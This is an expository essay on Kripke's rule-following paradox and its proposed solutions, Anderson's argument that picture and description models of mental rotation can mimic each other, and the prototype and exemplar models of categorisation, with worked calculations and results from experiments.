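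Jared Warren's 2020 version does not require a giant brain. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) describes it in detail. People add long numbers column by column, and each column involves only two digits and perhaps a carried 1. There are only 200 such problems (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry). At one column a second, Jones would need more than 31,000 years to add two numbers of a trillion digits each. But she is disposed to add each column correctly if she reaches it. Warren calls the set of linked dispositions a composite disposition to give the sum.

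This is a good answer to the first objection, and Guardo finds it promising. To deal with mistakes, Warren counts only dispositions that meet three conditions:

- The situation is normal, which means that nothing such as drink or exhaustion is interfering with the person's thinking.
- The disposition is general, so that the person gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations.
- The answer is stable, so that other answers become a vanishing share of the total as the person keeps rechecking.

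Jones means plus, on this theory, if the dispositions that pass these tests give sums.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even under Warren's conditions, a sober, alert Jones who always gives the sum might mean some other function and be answering wrongly every time. To exclude this, Warren would have to define normal situations as ones in which Jones means addition, which is circular. Guardo asks why her sober dispositions should fix her meaning, since even while sober she also has dispositions to give other answers when drunk. Warren cannot say that the sober dispositions count because they produce the right answers, since they are supposed to explain what makes an answer right. Guardo grants that if the sober dispositions fix meaning, our words mean roughly what we thought they did, but he thinks Warren has given no reason to believe that they do fix it.

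Berg's (2025) *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* raises a more technical objection to stability. Suppose Jones works out 68 + 57 repeatedly and always says 125. "Temporal quadding" means quadding on tries whose number is prime (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and adding on all the others. By that standard, she is wrong 25 times in her first 100 tries, 168 times in her first 1,000 and 78,498 times in her first million. The share of wrong answers falls from 25% to under 8% and continues towards zero, so her answers are stable for temporal quadding as well as for adding. Warren could add that Jones means the function that best fits her answers, and adding fits all of them. But real people make occasional mistakes, and some contrived function will fit their answers, including the mistakes, better than adding does.

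Berg also notes that a person may use a word in a second sense only rarely. Someone who nearly always uses "bank" for financial institutions may once use it for the side of a river, and a theory that bases a word's meaning on the overwhelming majority of its uses risks treating this as an error.

Warren's theory therefore needs not only the behaviour itself but also some circumstances that count more than others in determining meaning. He tries to identify these as the conditions in which human thinking evolved and developed, which at least avoids mentioning meaning. That seems to me a reasonable way to say when a mind is working normally, but it does not explain why a normally working mind must be using "plus" correctly.

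### Green, grue and natural meanings

The sceptic's trick resembles an older one by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before 2100 or blue from 2100 onwards. Every emerald examined so far was green at the time, and therefore also grue. We expect emeralds to be green in 2100, but the same observations seem to support predicting that they will be grue then, which would make them blue. Goodman asked why the first prediction is better.

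*Meaning and Rule-Following* compares the question of whether emeralds are green or grue with the question of whether you can be sure that by "green" you mean green and not grue. The two are easy to confuse because both involve the same observations and the word "grue". Someone who lives until 2100 can look at the emeralds and find out which prediction was right. She will also hear what people then call "green", but this will not settle what they meant before. If they call grass "green" but not the sky, the sceptic can say that they used to mean grue and have begun to misapply the word. Even knowing the future colour of every emerald would not answer his question.

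David Lewis proposed an answer that covers both "green" and "plus". In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that when a person's use of a word fits several candidate meanings, the word means the most natural one. In his view, some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them really are alike. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. Similarly, someone who adds large numbers is going on as before, whereas, in Lewis's words, "quadding is worse by a disjunction", since its definition needs an "or".

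Lewis also used naturalness to explain what makes something a law of nature, so he did not invent it just to defeat the sceptic. But Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. It is also hard to see how Jones can know what she means so easily if naturalness helps to fix it, because she has never investigated which functions are natural. James Shaw, in work partly inspired by Lewis, uses only the everyday idea of a regular and uniform continuation. On his view, "plus" means addition because addition continues Jones's clearly good answers most regularly.

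I think Lewis's proposal is strongest against artificial rivals such as quus and grue. It helps much less with an ordinary concept such as "cup". A rule about height and a rule about handles may both be fairly natural, and one cut-off between containers 8 and 13 is unlikely to be more natural than another. The proposal also goes beyond Jones's behaviour by assuming that the world contains objective similarities and that these partly determine what people mean.

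### Meaning as a basic fact

Jones could also reply that she meant plus, and that this is a fact about her mind that does not consist in dispositions, feelings or anything else. Kripke thought this reply might be irrefutable but called it "desperate". It does not explain how a finite mind can be in a state that settles the answers to infinitely many additions. The British philosopher Crispin Wright (1984) asked how such a state could settle so many answers and still be something that each of us knows about without inference.

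Defenders of basic facts about meaning reply that Kripke did not show what is wrong with them. Colin McGinn objected that the sceptic just assumes that we must be able to explain meaning in terms of something else. Boghossian (1989) argued similarly that Kripke needed to show that facts about meaning are unacceptably strange, and had not done so. This criticism is fair, because the sceptic infers "nothing fixes her meaning" from "nothing else about Jones fixes her meaning".

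But the reply can lead to a conclusion that is hard to accept. In later work, Boghossian argued that if meaning is determinate, it does not depend entirely on non-semantic facts, which are facts we can describe without mentioning meaning or content. Two people could then be exactly alike in brain, behaviour and surroundings, so that no psychologist could tell them apart, even though one meant plus and the other meant a function that differs from plus only for unreachable numbers. Others who think facts about meaning are basic hold that meaning may still depend on the rest of the facts, even though nobody can explain it in terms of them.

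Hannah Ginsborg looks for a middle position. On her view, Jones means something by "plus" because Jones is disposed to answer in certain ways and also regards those answers as appropriate. Jones can have this sense of appropriateness without first grasping a rule, which explains why answering 125 does not feel like a guess to her. Critics reply that a pattern of responses still fits more than one function, even if Jones regards it as appropriate.

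### Agreement with other people

In his own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, Kripke conceded to the sceptic that no fact settles whether someone means plus or quus. He suggested that people are still entitled to say "Jones means addition by 'plus'" if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if her mistakes are ordinary slips and nothing as bizarre as 5 for 68 + 57. Speaking this way is useful because it helps people tell whom they can rely on, as when someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does.

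*Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* compares this with the Scottish philosopher David Hume's treatment of causes. Hume kept the sentence "fire causes heat" but took it to express the regular connection we have observed, with no hidden necessity behind it. Kripke likewise kept the sentence "Jones means addition" without positing a hidden fact behind it. On this view, we can say of one another that we mean the same thing because we agree about sums, not the other way round.

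Kripke did not propose that the meaning of "plus" is fixed by the answers most people are disposed to give. That would be a dispositional theory of a community, which also has only finitely many dispositions. On that theory, if everyone forgot to carry, 28 would become the correct answer to 19 + 19. As Wright concluded, the community does no better than the lone speaker at supplying an objective meaning.

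The main objection is that the solution needs the kind of fact it gives up. Suppose people should say "Jones means addition" only when her answers agree with theirs. They have applied the word "agree" to finitely many cases, so the sceptic can suggest that it meant "agree before 2100 and disagree afterwards". Unless something rules this out, there is no definite condition for saying that Jones means addition. Kripke's defender can reply that people simply go on in the same way and need nothing to justify it. That may be true, but it describes their behaviour without explaining how any of it could be correct. The solution relies on other people's responses as well as Jones's, and on their ability to recognise agreement.

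### Writing down a definition

Suppose somebody asks Jones to end the argument by writing down exactly what she means. For "plus", this leads back to the instruction about marbles. Ordinary words have the same problem. Kripke invented the word "tabair", which covers chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and tables everywhere else. If Jones has never used "table" at the tower, her past use of the word fits both table and tabair. She might write that a table is a piece of furniture for putting things on. The sceptic will suggest that she means "for putting things on or, at the base of the Eiffel Tower, for sitting on". If she adds "and I do not mean tabairs", he can reinterpret "not".

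A longer definition gives the sceptic more words to reinterpret. A person who defines her own concept in words therefore produces more behaviour to interpret, rather than showing anyone the concept directly. Defining the word silently to herself doesn't help, since the sceptic can reinterpret her thoughts too.

Definitions are still useful between people who already understand the rest of each other's words. If a friend wonders whether Jones counts stools as tables, Jones's definition of "table" may settle the question. Definitions also leave undecided cases that the people who wrote them never imagined, which philosophers call open texture. People can notice such a gap and decide how to fill it, but the sceptic's problem arises even for a table that the definition plainly covers.

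### If the sceptic were right

If there were no facts about meaning, Jones's word "cup" would have no extension. A researcher could still predict, perhaps very accurately, which containers she will call cups. But no fact would make it true or false that a new container falls under her concept, so neither she nor the researcher could be wrong about it. Her past labels could not be mistakes either.

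Psychologists could not avoid this problem by studying mental representations instead of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Boghossian's point that the sceptic's arguments apply to anything that has content, mental or not. An inner symbol for cups would need something to make it stand for cups, rather than for cups until 2100 and saucers afterwards.

The sceptic's conclusion also undermines itself, because if no words mean anything, then neither do the words "no words mean anything". Kripke called the conclusion "insane and intolerable". Many philosophers are more certain that Jones meant plus than they are of any of the sceptic's premises, so they infer that at least one premise is false.

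They disagree about which assumption is to blame. McGinn blames the assumption that meaning must consist in something else. The philosopher John McDowell blames the idea that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can apply to anything. If understanding always required interpretation, each interpretation would need another, and Jones could never reach an answer. Barry Stroud thought the sceptic was demanding facts from which a person could learn how to use words before she understood any language, and that nothing could meet this demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we can drop the demand and still ask what makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect.

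I find the backwards argument convincing, but it is not a complete theory of meaning, because we can be sure that Jones meant plus without knowing what makes that true. Our confidence about 68 + 57 also doesn't carry over to container 11, since Jones might have no inclination either to call it a cup or to deny that it is one.

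## Rotating a letter in the mind: pictures or descriptions

Unlike Kripke's sceptic, psychologists generally assume that thoughts have definite contents, and they ask in what form the mind stores them. In the 1970s this became a dispute about mental imagery, the experience of seeing something "in the mind's eye" when it is not there. Some held that the mind stores something like a picture, and others something like a description. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, the psychologist John Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could not settle the matter. He claimed that, given a model of one kind, somebody could build a model of the other kind that gives the same responses at the same speeds, which he called mimicry.

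### Pictures and propositions

Hardly anyone on either side doubted that people experience imagery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes this experience from the picture-like representation that may or may not cause it, and criticizes the frequent use of "mental image" for both. A woman can vividly "see" her kitchen without anything in her head being laid out like a kitchen. Anderson remarked that such reports need not be taken literally, just as nobody would posit a mental swarm of bees because someone reported a mind swarming with ideas.

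Anderson used "picture" to mean information about light arranged in a spatial array, such as a grid of dots. Stephen Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz wrote a computer simulation in 1977 that stored an imagined object as points in a two-dimensional space. In his dual-code theory, Allan Paivio proposed two kinds of storage, one for visual information and one for words.

Their opponents, who included Zenon Pylyshyn and Anderson himself in earlier work with Gordon Bower, thought the mind stores both visual and verbal information as propositions. A proposition is true or false, and explicit rules determine how its parts fit together. It is more abstract than a sentence, so an English sentence and its French translation can express the same proposition.

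Pylyshyn argued in 1973 that images do not behave like pictures. When people forget part of a remembered room, they forget something meaningful, such as a lamp, whereas tearing a corner off a photograph may remove parts of several objects. Anderson answered by designing a deliberately crude picture model. It stored a chess position as several small overlapping grids, joined by links and tagged with strings of words such as "knight attacks king". If this model loses a grid, it loses a meaningful part of the position.

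Pylyshyn also thought that people could not describe pictures in words unless the mind had a third, abstract code to translate through. Anderson pointed out that if translating between two codes always required a third, translating into the third would require a fourth, and so on without end.

### The tilted letters

The most influential evidence for pictures came from experiments on mental rotation. In *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus*, Cooper and Shepard (1973) showed eight people at Stanford University one character at a time (G, J, R, 2, 5 or 7). Each character was normal or mirror-reversed and appeared in one of six orientations, 60 degrees apart. Participants pressed one button for "normal" and another for "backward", as quickly as they could without making mistakes. The mirror images are essential because people can usually name a tilted letter with little delay,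 whereas tilt slows them much more when they have to tell a letter from its reflection.

When participants had no advance information, their average response time rose from about 500 milliseconds for upright characters to about 1,000 for upside-down ones, an average increase of about 2.8 milliseconds per degree. Clockwise and anticlockwise tilts of the same size took about equally long. Cooper and Shepard concluded that people turn an inner copy of the character until it is upright and then compare it with their memory of the normal version.

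Small tilts of a letter added relatively little time, however, so the increase was not steady. In an earlier experiment by Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, people judged whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional object, and their times rose in a straight line with the angle between the drawings. One explanation that Cooper and Shepard considered, according to Koriat and Norman (1985), is that people may not need to rotate a familiar letter that is only slightly tilted.

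In other trials, participants saw an upright outline of the coming character for two seconds, followed by an arrow showing where its top would point. If the arrow stayed on for only 100 milliseconds, tilt slowed them as much as it had without advance information. If it stayed on for a second, they answered in about 400 milliseconds at every tilt. They reported that they had imagined the character, turned it to match the arrow and used the result as a template. When they saw an outline that was already tilted, they were only about 20 milliseconds faster than when they had to turn it themselves.

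The response times show only that people take longer to prepare or compare something when the angle is larger. The natural inference is that they were turning a picture, but they could also have been using a description that includes the angle.

### How one model mimics another

Anderson's argument begins by dividing a model into a set of possible inner representations and three kinds of process:

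- an encoding *E*, which converts a stimulus into a representation;
- an internal transformation *T*, which converts one representation into another;
- a decoding *D*, which converts a representation into a response.

Suppose the representations are pictures and *T* turns a picture by a small angle. For a letter that needs two such turns, the whole model is *D*·*T*·*T*·*E*, with the operations applied from right to left.

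Now take a second set of representations, such as descriptions. Let *f* be a rule that assigns each picture its own description, with no two pictures sharing one. The rule must have a computable inverse, *f*<sup>−1</sup>, which means that a definite procedure can recover the picture from the description. Anderson used *f* to construct the processes of a second model:

*E*\* = *f*·*E*

*T*\* = *f*·*T*·*f*<sup>−1</sup>

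*D*\* = *D*·*f*<sup>−1</sup>

The new encoding forms the picture and converts it into a description. The new transformation recovers the picture, turns it and describes the result. The new decoding recovers the picture and responds to it as the old model would. For the letter that needs two turns, the second model is

*D*\*·*T*\*·*T*\*·*E*\* = *D*·*f*<sup>−1</sup>·*f*·*T*·*f*<sup>−1</sup>·*f*·*T*·*f*<sup>−1</sup>·*f*·*E* = *D*·*T*·*T*·*E*.

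Wherever *f*<sup>−1</sup> follows *f*, the two cancel out, so the second model gives the same response as the first to every stimulus, for any number of turns.

The argument requires what Anderson called the preservation of internal distinctions. If the picture model stores two stimuli differently, the other model must too. Formally, *E*(*S*) = *f*<sup>−1</sup>(*E*\*(*S*)) for every stimulus *S*. The description "a letter R" alone would not meet this requirement, because it would be the same for a normal R and a reversed R, and no later process could distinguish them. If each description also corresponds to exactly one picture, a picture model can copy a description model as well.

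Matching reaction times requires a further assumption. The two models go through corresponding states in the same order, but *T*\* as defined above performs three operations where *T* performs one. Anderson therefore assumed that the mimicking model turns pictures faster, and converts them quickly enough, for each step of *T*\* to take exactly as long as the corresponding step of *T*. At the average speed in the letter task, the mimicking model would have to recover the picture, turn it by one degree and describe it again in 2.8 milliseconds. Anderson thought nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He also expected that a simpler *T*\* would usually be available, since the formula proves only that at least one exists.

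### The letter R as a grid and as a list

Anderson illustrated this with Cooper and Shepard's task. In his picture model, a letter is a grid of 1s and 0s that records which squares are filled. *E* copies the stimulus, and *T* turns the grid by a small angle. When the letter is upright, *D* measures the distance between the letter's filled squares and those of a stored R, and outputs "normal" if the distance is small enough.

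His description model represents an R as five straight lines and a half-circle, which join six points. Some statements in the description give the lengths of the lines and the angles between them. Others give the directions of five points from the sixth, where the stem meets the middle bar. The table shows these directions in degrees, measured anticlockwise from a line pointing right. The values for the upright R are Anderson's, and the others follow from them.

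| Point on the letter | Upright R | R tilted 60° clockwise | Upright reversed R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stem | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Top bar meets the curve | 63 | 3 | 117 |
| Middle bar meets the curve | 0 | 300 | 180 |
| Foot of the stem | 270 | 210 | 270 |
| Foot of the leg | 315 | 255 | 225 |

To turn the tilted R upright, *T*\* can add one degree to all five directions sixty times, without converting anything into a grid. *D*\* then compares the result with the stored values for an upright R. A reversed letter would end up with the values in the last column, and the model would answer "backward". The model can also prepare for a tilted letter by changing the directions in its stored description before the letter appears, so Cooper and Shepard's advance information does not favour the grid.

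Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that a description model has no reason to change an angle gradually. It could turn a letter by 180 degrees at once by swapping left with right and top with bottom. The list in the table allows an even quicker method. Whatever the tilt, the point where the top bar meets the curve lies 27 degrees clockwise of the top of the stem on a normal R, and 27 degrees anticlockwise on a reversed one. A model that checked this would take equally long at every tilt. People do not, so the theorist has to forbid the shortcut.

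Anderson replied that picture theorists also have to assume that turning is gradual, because a computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees in one step as easily as by one degree. This is a good reply, because neither a grid nor a list explains why people should pass through the angles in between.

But the two models are not quite equivalent, because the grid has a difficulty of its own. Suppose it is 21 squares wide. When the letter turns by one degree, a filled square ten squares from the centre moves by only 0.17 of a square's width. If the model rounds each position to the nearest square, every filled square stays where it was and the letter never turns. With larger steps the letter would turn, but repeated rounding would make it ragged, whereas adding degrees to a list leaves the shape intact. Anderson's formula guarantees a description model that reproduces even the raggedness, but that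 model has to recover the grid and turn it each time. The simpler list model, which makes his example persuasive, matches the grid only approximately.

### Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He denied that an invertible function always relates the corresponding states of rival theories. He also denied that propositional models are as credible as image models just because they can account for the same data. He thought that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that models that treat images as analog seem to differ from propositional models in this way.

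Anderson's requirement of an invertible function is open to criticism. He assumed people generally accept that propositions can express everything in a picture. This is certainly true of a grid, since one can write a statement for every square, such as "the square in row 3, column 5 is filled". But that list is little more than the picture in words. The descriptions that interested psychologists omit most of this detail, and a description does not meet Anderson's condition if it omits something the picture model uses. His theorem is therefore most secure for descriptions like the square-by-square list, which are the least interesting.

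Pylyshyn favoured propositions, but he thought that evidence could decide between the theories. Like Chomsky, he held that the possibility of another hypothesis fitting the data makes psychology no more indeterminate than physics. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains that when two programs give the same outputs, only indirect evidence about their intermediate states can favour one of them. According to Pylyshyn, the main evidence of this kind is relative complexity, or how much harder some problems are than others.

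For example, one person might work out 7 × 98 by adding 98 sevens together, while another uses the column method taught at school. Both get 686, but the first person should take about eight times as long on 7 × 98 as on 7 × 12, and the second should not.

Anderson replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). His original paper already had an answer to such evidence. If each step in the mimicking model takes as long as the corresponding step in the model it mimics, each problem is equally hard for both.

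The weak point in this answer is that a theorist modelling one task can choose however long each step needs to take. That is harder if the same operations have to explain many tasks. If changing an angle in a description took 2.8 milliseconds per degree when people judge letters but no time when they plan a route, the theorist would have to explain the difference. Anderson accepted that such mismatches could count against a theory, although he classed them under parsimony and efficiency rather than behavioural evidence.

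Pylyshyn also explained many imagery results differently. *Seeing and Visualizing* asks the reader to imagine dropping a ball from ten feet and then from five. The first fall takes longer in the imagination because people make the imagined ball behave as they believe a real one would, not because images are subject to gravity. They even reproduce their mistakes, since in unpublished studies by Ian Howard people expected heavier objects to fall faster. Perhaps imagined objects also turn gradually because people know that real objects do. If so, the response times are evidence of what people know about rotation, but not of how they store that knowledge.

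That explanation is less convincing for Cooper and Shepard's letters. The participants had to answer quickly, so they had no reason to take an extra half-second over an upside-down R just to imitate the time a real letter would take to turn.

### Rivals or two notations?

If Anderson's two models match state for state and step for step, they may not disagree. Anderson himself agreed with people who felt that the match made the distinction between the models almost meaningless. He compared them to the wave and particle models of light, which are each convenient for different calculations. It didn't trouble him that a successful model of human intelligence might have many equivalents, because it could then be right in more than one way.

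Whether the models are notational variants depends on what their supporters claim. Suppose a psychologist claims only that the mind passes through a series of states, each corresponding to a letter at a certain angle and each taking a certain time. A grid and a list are then two ways of writing this down, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Kosslyn claimed more. Supporters of picture theories now usually call images "depictive", meaning that each part of the representation stands for a part of the object and distances within it correspond to distances on the object. If something in the brain is depictive, damage to one patch of it might remove the bottom left corner of every imagined letter. Damage to a list might remove the length of one line. The theories are rivals because they make different claims about the world.

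The rule *f* works much like Quine's proxy functions. But on this reading of the dispute, there may be a fact about whether the mind uses pictures or descriptions, since part of the brain could be depictive even if no behaviour revealed it.

### Parsimony, efficiency and the brain

Anderson named three considerations that might narrow the choice. One of them, parsimony, favours a single propositional code, because one set of laws could then cover both words and pictures. The code would lose this advantage if visual and verbal information obeyed different laws. In one experiment, Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny found that people recognised shapes with 24 corners as quickly as shapes with six. Matching verbal material, by contrast, seemed to take longer as the material became more complex. A propositional model could reproduce both results if it processed all parts of a shape at once but did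 not use this ability for words, which Anderson thought "outrageously inefficient".

Anderson found it plausible, for reasons of efficiency, that people have separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information. He drew an analogy with the programming language INTERLISP, which had separate formats for lists, arrays and strings of text because programs ran much faster with the right one. His own 1983 theory of the mind, ACT\*, had three codes.

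However, he doubted that efficiency could show what each code is like. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had argued that a map is better than a table of distances for telling whether three cities lie on a straight line. Anderson replied that a computer can check whether two of the distances add up to the third, as 300 and 500 miles add up to 800. Which format is better therefore depends on what the machine can do quickly.

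Physiological data could in principle show whether the mind uses pictures or propositions. Anderson imagined finding a grid on the brain's surface that matched a picture of an object, and he thought it would be unreasonable to explain such a discovery away. In 1978 the main physiological evidence was that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. This proves little, since both halves might use propositions but run different procedures on them.

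Researchers have since found that the brain contains something like Anderson's grid. Early visual cortex, at the back of the brain, has maps in which neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring cells. The dispute is now largely about whether imagery uses these maps. Kosslyn (1994) reported activity in this region during imagery, at different places for large and small images. In 1999 he and his colleagues disrupted the region with magnetic pulses, and people became slower at comparing both imagined and visible stripes. This suggests that the activity contributes to the task rather than merely accompanying it.

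Pylyshyn was not persuaded, and complained in *Mental imagery* (2002) that the picture view was still nearly universal among imagery researchers. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, he argued that the capacity for imagery is independent of the capacity for vision. Some later evidence supports him on this point. Bridge and colleagues, in *Vivid visual mental imagery in the absence of the primary visual cortex* (2012), described a man who had lost almost all of his primary visual cortex but still had vivid imagery. Spagna and colleagues, in *Visual mental imagery engages the left fusiform gyrus, but not the early visual cortex* (2021), pooled 46 brain-imaging studies and found reliable activity further forward in the brain, but no evidence of it in early visual cortex.

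But pooled averages can miss fine patterns of activity. Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, studied people who say they have no visual imagery. The researchers could use activity in early visual cortex to tell which pattern these people were trying to imagine. In a comparison group with ordinary imagery, this activity resembled the response to seeing the pattern, but in the people who reported no imagery it did not. A visual map can apparently carry information about an imagined object without containing a copy of what the person would see.

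These findings make it likely that early visual maps take part in some imagery, but they count against the idea that all imagery depends on a picture in those maps. They are also little help in explaining Cooper and Shepard's results with letters, because most of the experiments did not involve rotation. The closest recording of a gradual turn comes from a monkey that Georgopoulos and colleagues (1989), in *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector*, trained to move its arm at right angles to the direction of a light. Before the arm moved, the direction signalled jointly by a group of cells in motor cortex turned from the light towards the planned movement, through the directions in between. This looks more like a changing angle than a turning picture, although cells that control an arm may work differently from those that represent a letter.

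The brain may also use a format that neither side proposed. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*, Wadia and colleagues (2024) recorded from single cells in patients as they looked at objects and later imagined them. For most of the visually responsive cells, the firing rate depended on an object's position along some dimension of appearance, and about 40% of those cells followed the same code during imagery. Such a code resembles a set of coordinates rather than a picture or a description.

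## Sorting objects into categories: prototypes or remembered examples

Anderson built his two models of a rotated letter to give the same answers. Psychologists have also disagreed about what people store when they learn a category such as dogs or chairs, but the simplest versions of those rival models predict different answers. In the prototype model, a learner compares a new object with her summary of each category, such as a typical dog, while in the exemplar model she compares it with every member she has encountered.

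### From similarity to a choice

Suppose every object has four features, each with two possible values, written 1 and 0. If the features are colour, shape, size and number, 1001 might be a card showing one small red circle, and 0110 a card showing two large blue triangles.

Both models need a measure of how similar two objects are. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, gave identical objects a similarity of 1 and multiplied this by a number between 0 and 1 for every feature on which two objects differ. The number can vary from feature to feature. If it is always 0.3, objects that differ on one, two, three or four features have similarities of 0.3, 0.09, 0.027 and 0.0081. If the number for one feature is close to 0, a difference on that feature can outweigh many resemblances, which is why people don't class a shop mannequin as a person.

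Later exemplar models derive the same rule from distances. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* sets similarity equal to *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>, where *d* is the psychological distance between two objects. If *d* is the sum of the differences on each feature, each difference multiplies the similarity by a factor below 1. For example, a mismatch that adds 1.2 to the distance multiplies the similarity by about 0.3.

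In the exemplar model, *S*<sub>A</sub> is the sum of an object's similarities to all the stored members of category A. In the prototype model, *S*<sub>A</sub> is its similarity to the prototype of A. *S*<sub>B</sub> is the corresponding number for category B. The probability that a person puts object *x* in category A is then, in both models,

*P*(A | *x*) = *S*<sub>A</sub> / (*S*<sub>A</sub> + *S*<sub>B</sub>).

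The two models therefore share a measure of similarity and a rule for responding, and differ only in what they store.

### Nine cards

Medin and Schaffer looked for a set of objects for which the models would make different predictions. Psychologists call their design the 5-4 design because category A has five members (1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111) and category B has four (1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000). No single feature separates the categories, but 1 is generally more common in A and 0 in B, so the natural prototypes are 1111 for A and 0000 for B.

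The test concerns the first two members of A, 1110 and 1010. The table gives their similarity to each of the nine stored objects.

| Stored object | Category | Similarity to 1110 | Similarity to 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1010 | A | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1011 | A | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 1101 | A | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| 0111 | A | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| 1100 | B | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0110 | B | 0.3 | 0.09 |
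| 0001 | B | 0.0081 | 0.027 |
| 0000 | B | 0.027 | 0.09 |

For 1110, the similarities add up to 1.57 for category A and 0.635 for category B, so the exemplar model gives a probability of 1.57 / 2.205, or about 0.71, that a person will answer "A". For 1010, the sums are 1.654 and 0.297, and the probability is about 0.85. The probability is higher for 1010 because it has two close neighbours in A and none in B, whereas 1110 has one close neighbour in A and two in B.

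The prototype model predicts the opposite. The object 1110 differs from 1111 on one feature and from 0000 on three, so the probability of "A" is 0.3 / 0.327, or about 0.92. The object 1010 differs from each prototype on two features, so its probability is 0.5.

Changing the importance of the features cannot reverse the prototype model's prediction. The two objects differ only on the second feature, where 1110 matches the prototype of A and 1010 does not. If a person ignores that feature, the objects tie. They also tie if the prototype of B is 0100 instead of 0000, which is a reasonable choice because the members of B are evenly split on the second feature. Medin and Schaffer pointed out that the same holds for a larger class of theories they called independent cue models, in which each feature counts for or against a category regardless of the other features.

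### What the participants did

Medin and Schaffer showed 32 adults the nine cards one at a time, up to 16 times each, and told them after every answer whether it was right. The shapes and colours that made up 1110 varied between participants, so no peculiarity of one card could explain the results. People made an average of 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, a statistically reliable difference in the direction the exemplar model predicts.

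Another experiment with the same design used simple drawings of faces that differed in features such as the length of the nose. This task was harder, and only 14 of 32 people managed a run through all nine faces without an error. People averaged 5.5 errors on 1110 and 4.2 on 1010, but the difference was reliable only among those 14. When Medin and Schaffer then asked everyone to answer as fast as possible, each of the 14 was faster on 1010.

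The models also predicted how often people would choose each category in a later test without feedback, which included the seven possible objects that had not appeared in training. Here the exemplar model had hardly any advantage. With the cards, the correlation between the predicted and observed order of the objects was 0.81 for the exemplar model and 0.79 for the independent cue model. With the faces, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.89. The independent cue model reached these correlations only with an additional parameter for people's memory of the training objects. In the test with faces, people put 1110 and 1010 in category A 97% of the time each.

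These results are good evidence against the simple prototype model, because it cannot make 1010 easier than 1110. They test the exemplar model less severely, because it can predict either order. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.9 instead of 0.3, its probabilities are 0.576 for 1110 and 0.574 for 1010, which narrowly reverses the order. Medin and Schaffer acknowledged that their prediction depended on the parameters, but it holds for a wide range of them.

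### Prototypes that nobody stored

Before 1978, much of the evidence for stored summaries came from experiments in which people seemed to know a prototype they had never seen. In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort dot patterns that were distorted versions of a few originals. People later sorted the unseen originals better than other new patterns. Over days or weeks, they also got worse at sorting the patterns they had studied than they did at sorting the originals, relative to how well they had sorted each at first. These results seemed to show that people had formed a summary that lasted longer than their memories of particular patterns.

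However, the exemplar formula produces part of this result without a summary. The prototype 1111 is not among Medin and Schaffer's nine training cards, but it differs from four members of A on only one feature. The exemplar model predicts that people will put 1111 in A with a probability of about 0.86, compared with 0.71 for 1110, which they have studied. In the experiment with cards, none of the participants realized that 1111 was new, and they put it in A 94% of the time, compared with 78% for 1110.

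Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, went further with a computer simulation called MINERVA 2, which stores only a separate record of every experience. Each record is a list of features with the value +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the feature is missing. A cue activates all the records at once, and each record's activation is the cube of its similarity to the cue. Cubing makes close matches dominate, since a record with a similarity of 0.8 is 64 times as active as one with a similarity of 0.2. The simulation then adds up the features of all the records, weighted by their activation. Hintzman called the result an echo.

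The five members of category A show how an echo can resemble a prototype. If we write 0 as −1 and the cue "A" activates all five members equally, their values on the four features sum to +3, +1, +3 and +1. Every sum is positive, so the echo has the pattern 1111, although no stored object has that pattern.

In Hintzman's simulations, each category had three, six or nine members, and each member differed from an unstored prototype on 4 of 13 features. When the model was cued with the name of a nine-member category, the correlation between the echo and the prototype averaged 0.79. In his illustrated example, only one feature of the echo had the wrong sign, so the echo was closer to the prototype than any stored record was.

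Hintzman then gave each stored feature a 75% chance of being erased. This made MINERVA 2 less accurate at classifying both old examples and prototypes, but the drop was larger for old examples, as it is in people. Classifying an old example depends heavily on its one exact record, which may be badly damaged, whereas a prototype is moderately similar to several records. Forgetting was faster in the simulation than in people, though Hintzman reduced the gap by storing six copies of each example.

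The simulation shows that good performance on an unseen prototype is poor evidence that people store a summary. It does not prove that they store only examples, because he did not try to fit the exact numbers from any experiment.

### Parameters and memories

Defenders of prototypes have also questioned how much the 5-4 design can establish. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) argued that research had concentrated on small categories that are hard to tell apart, and on performance at the end of learning. Both could encourage people to memorize examples. When they followed learning from the beginning, the exemplar model fit the data better throughout for categories of this kind. For larger and more distinct categories, the prototype model fit better at first and gradually lost its advantage.

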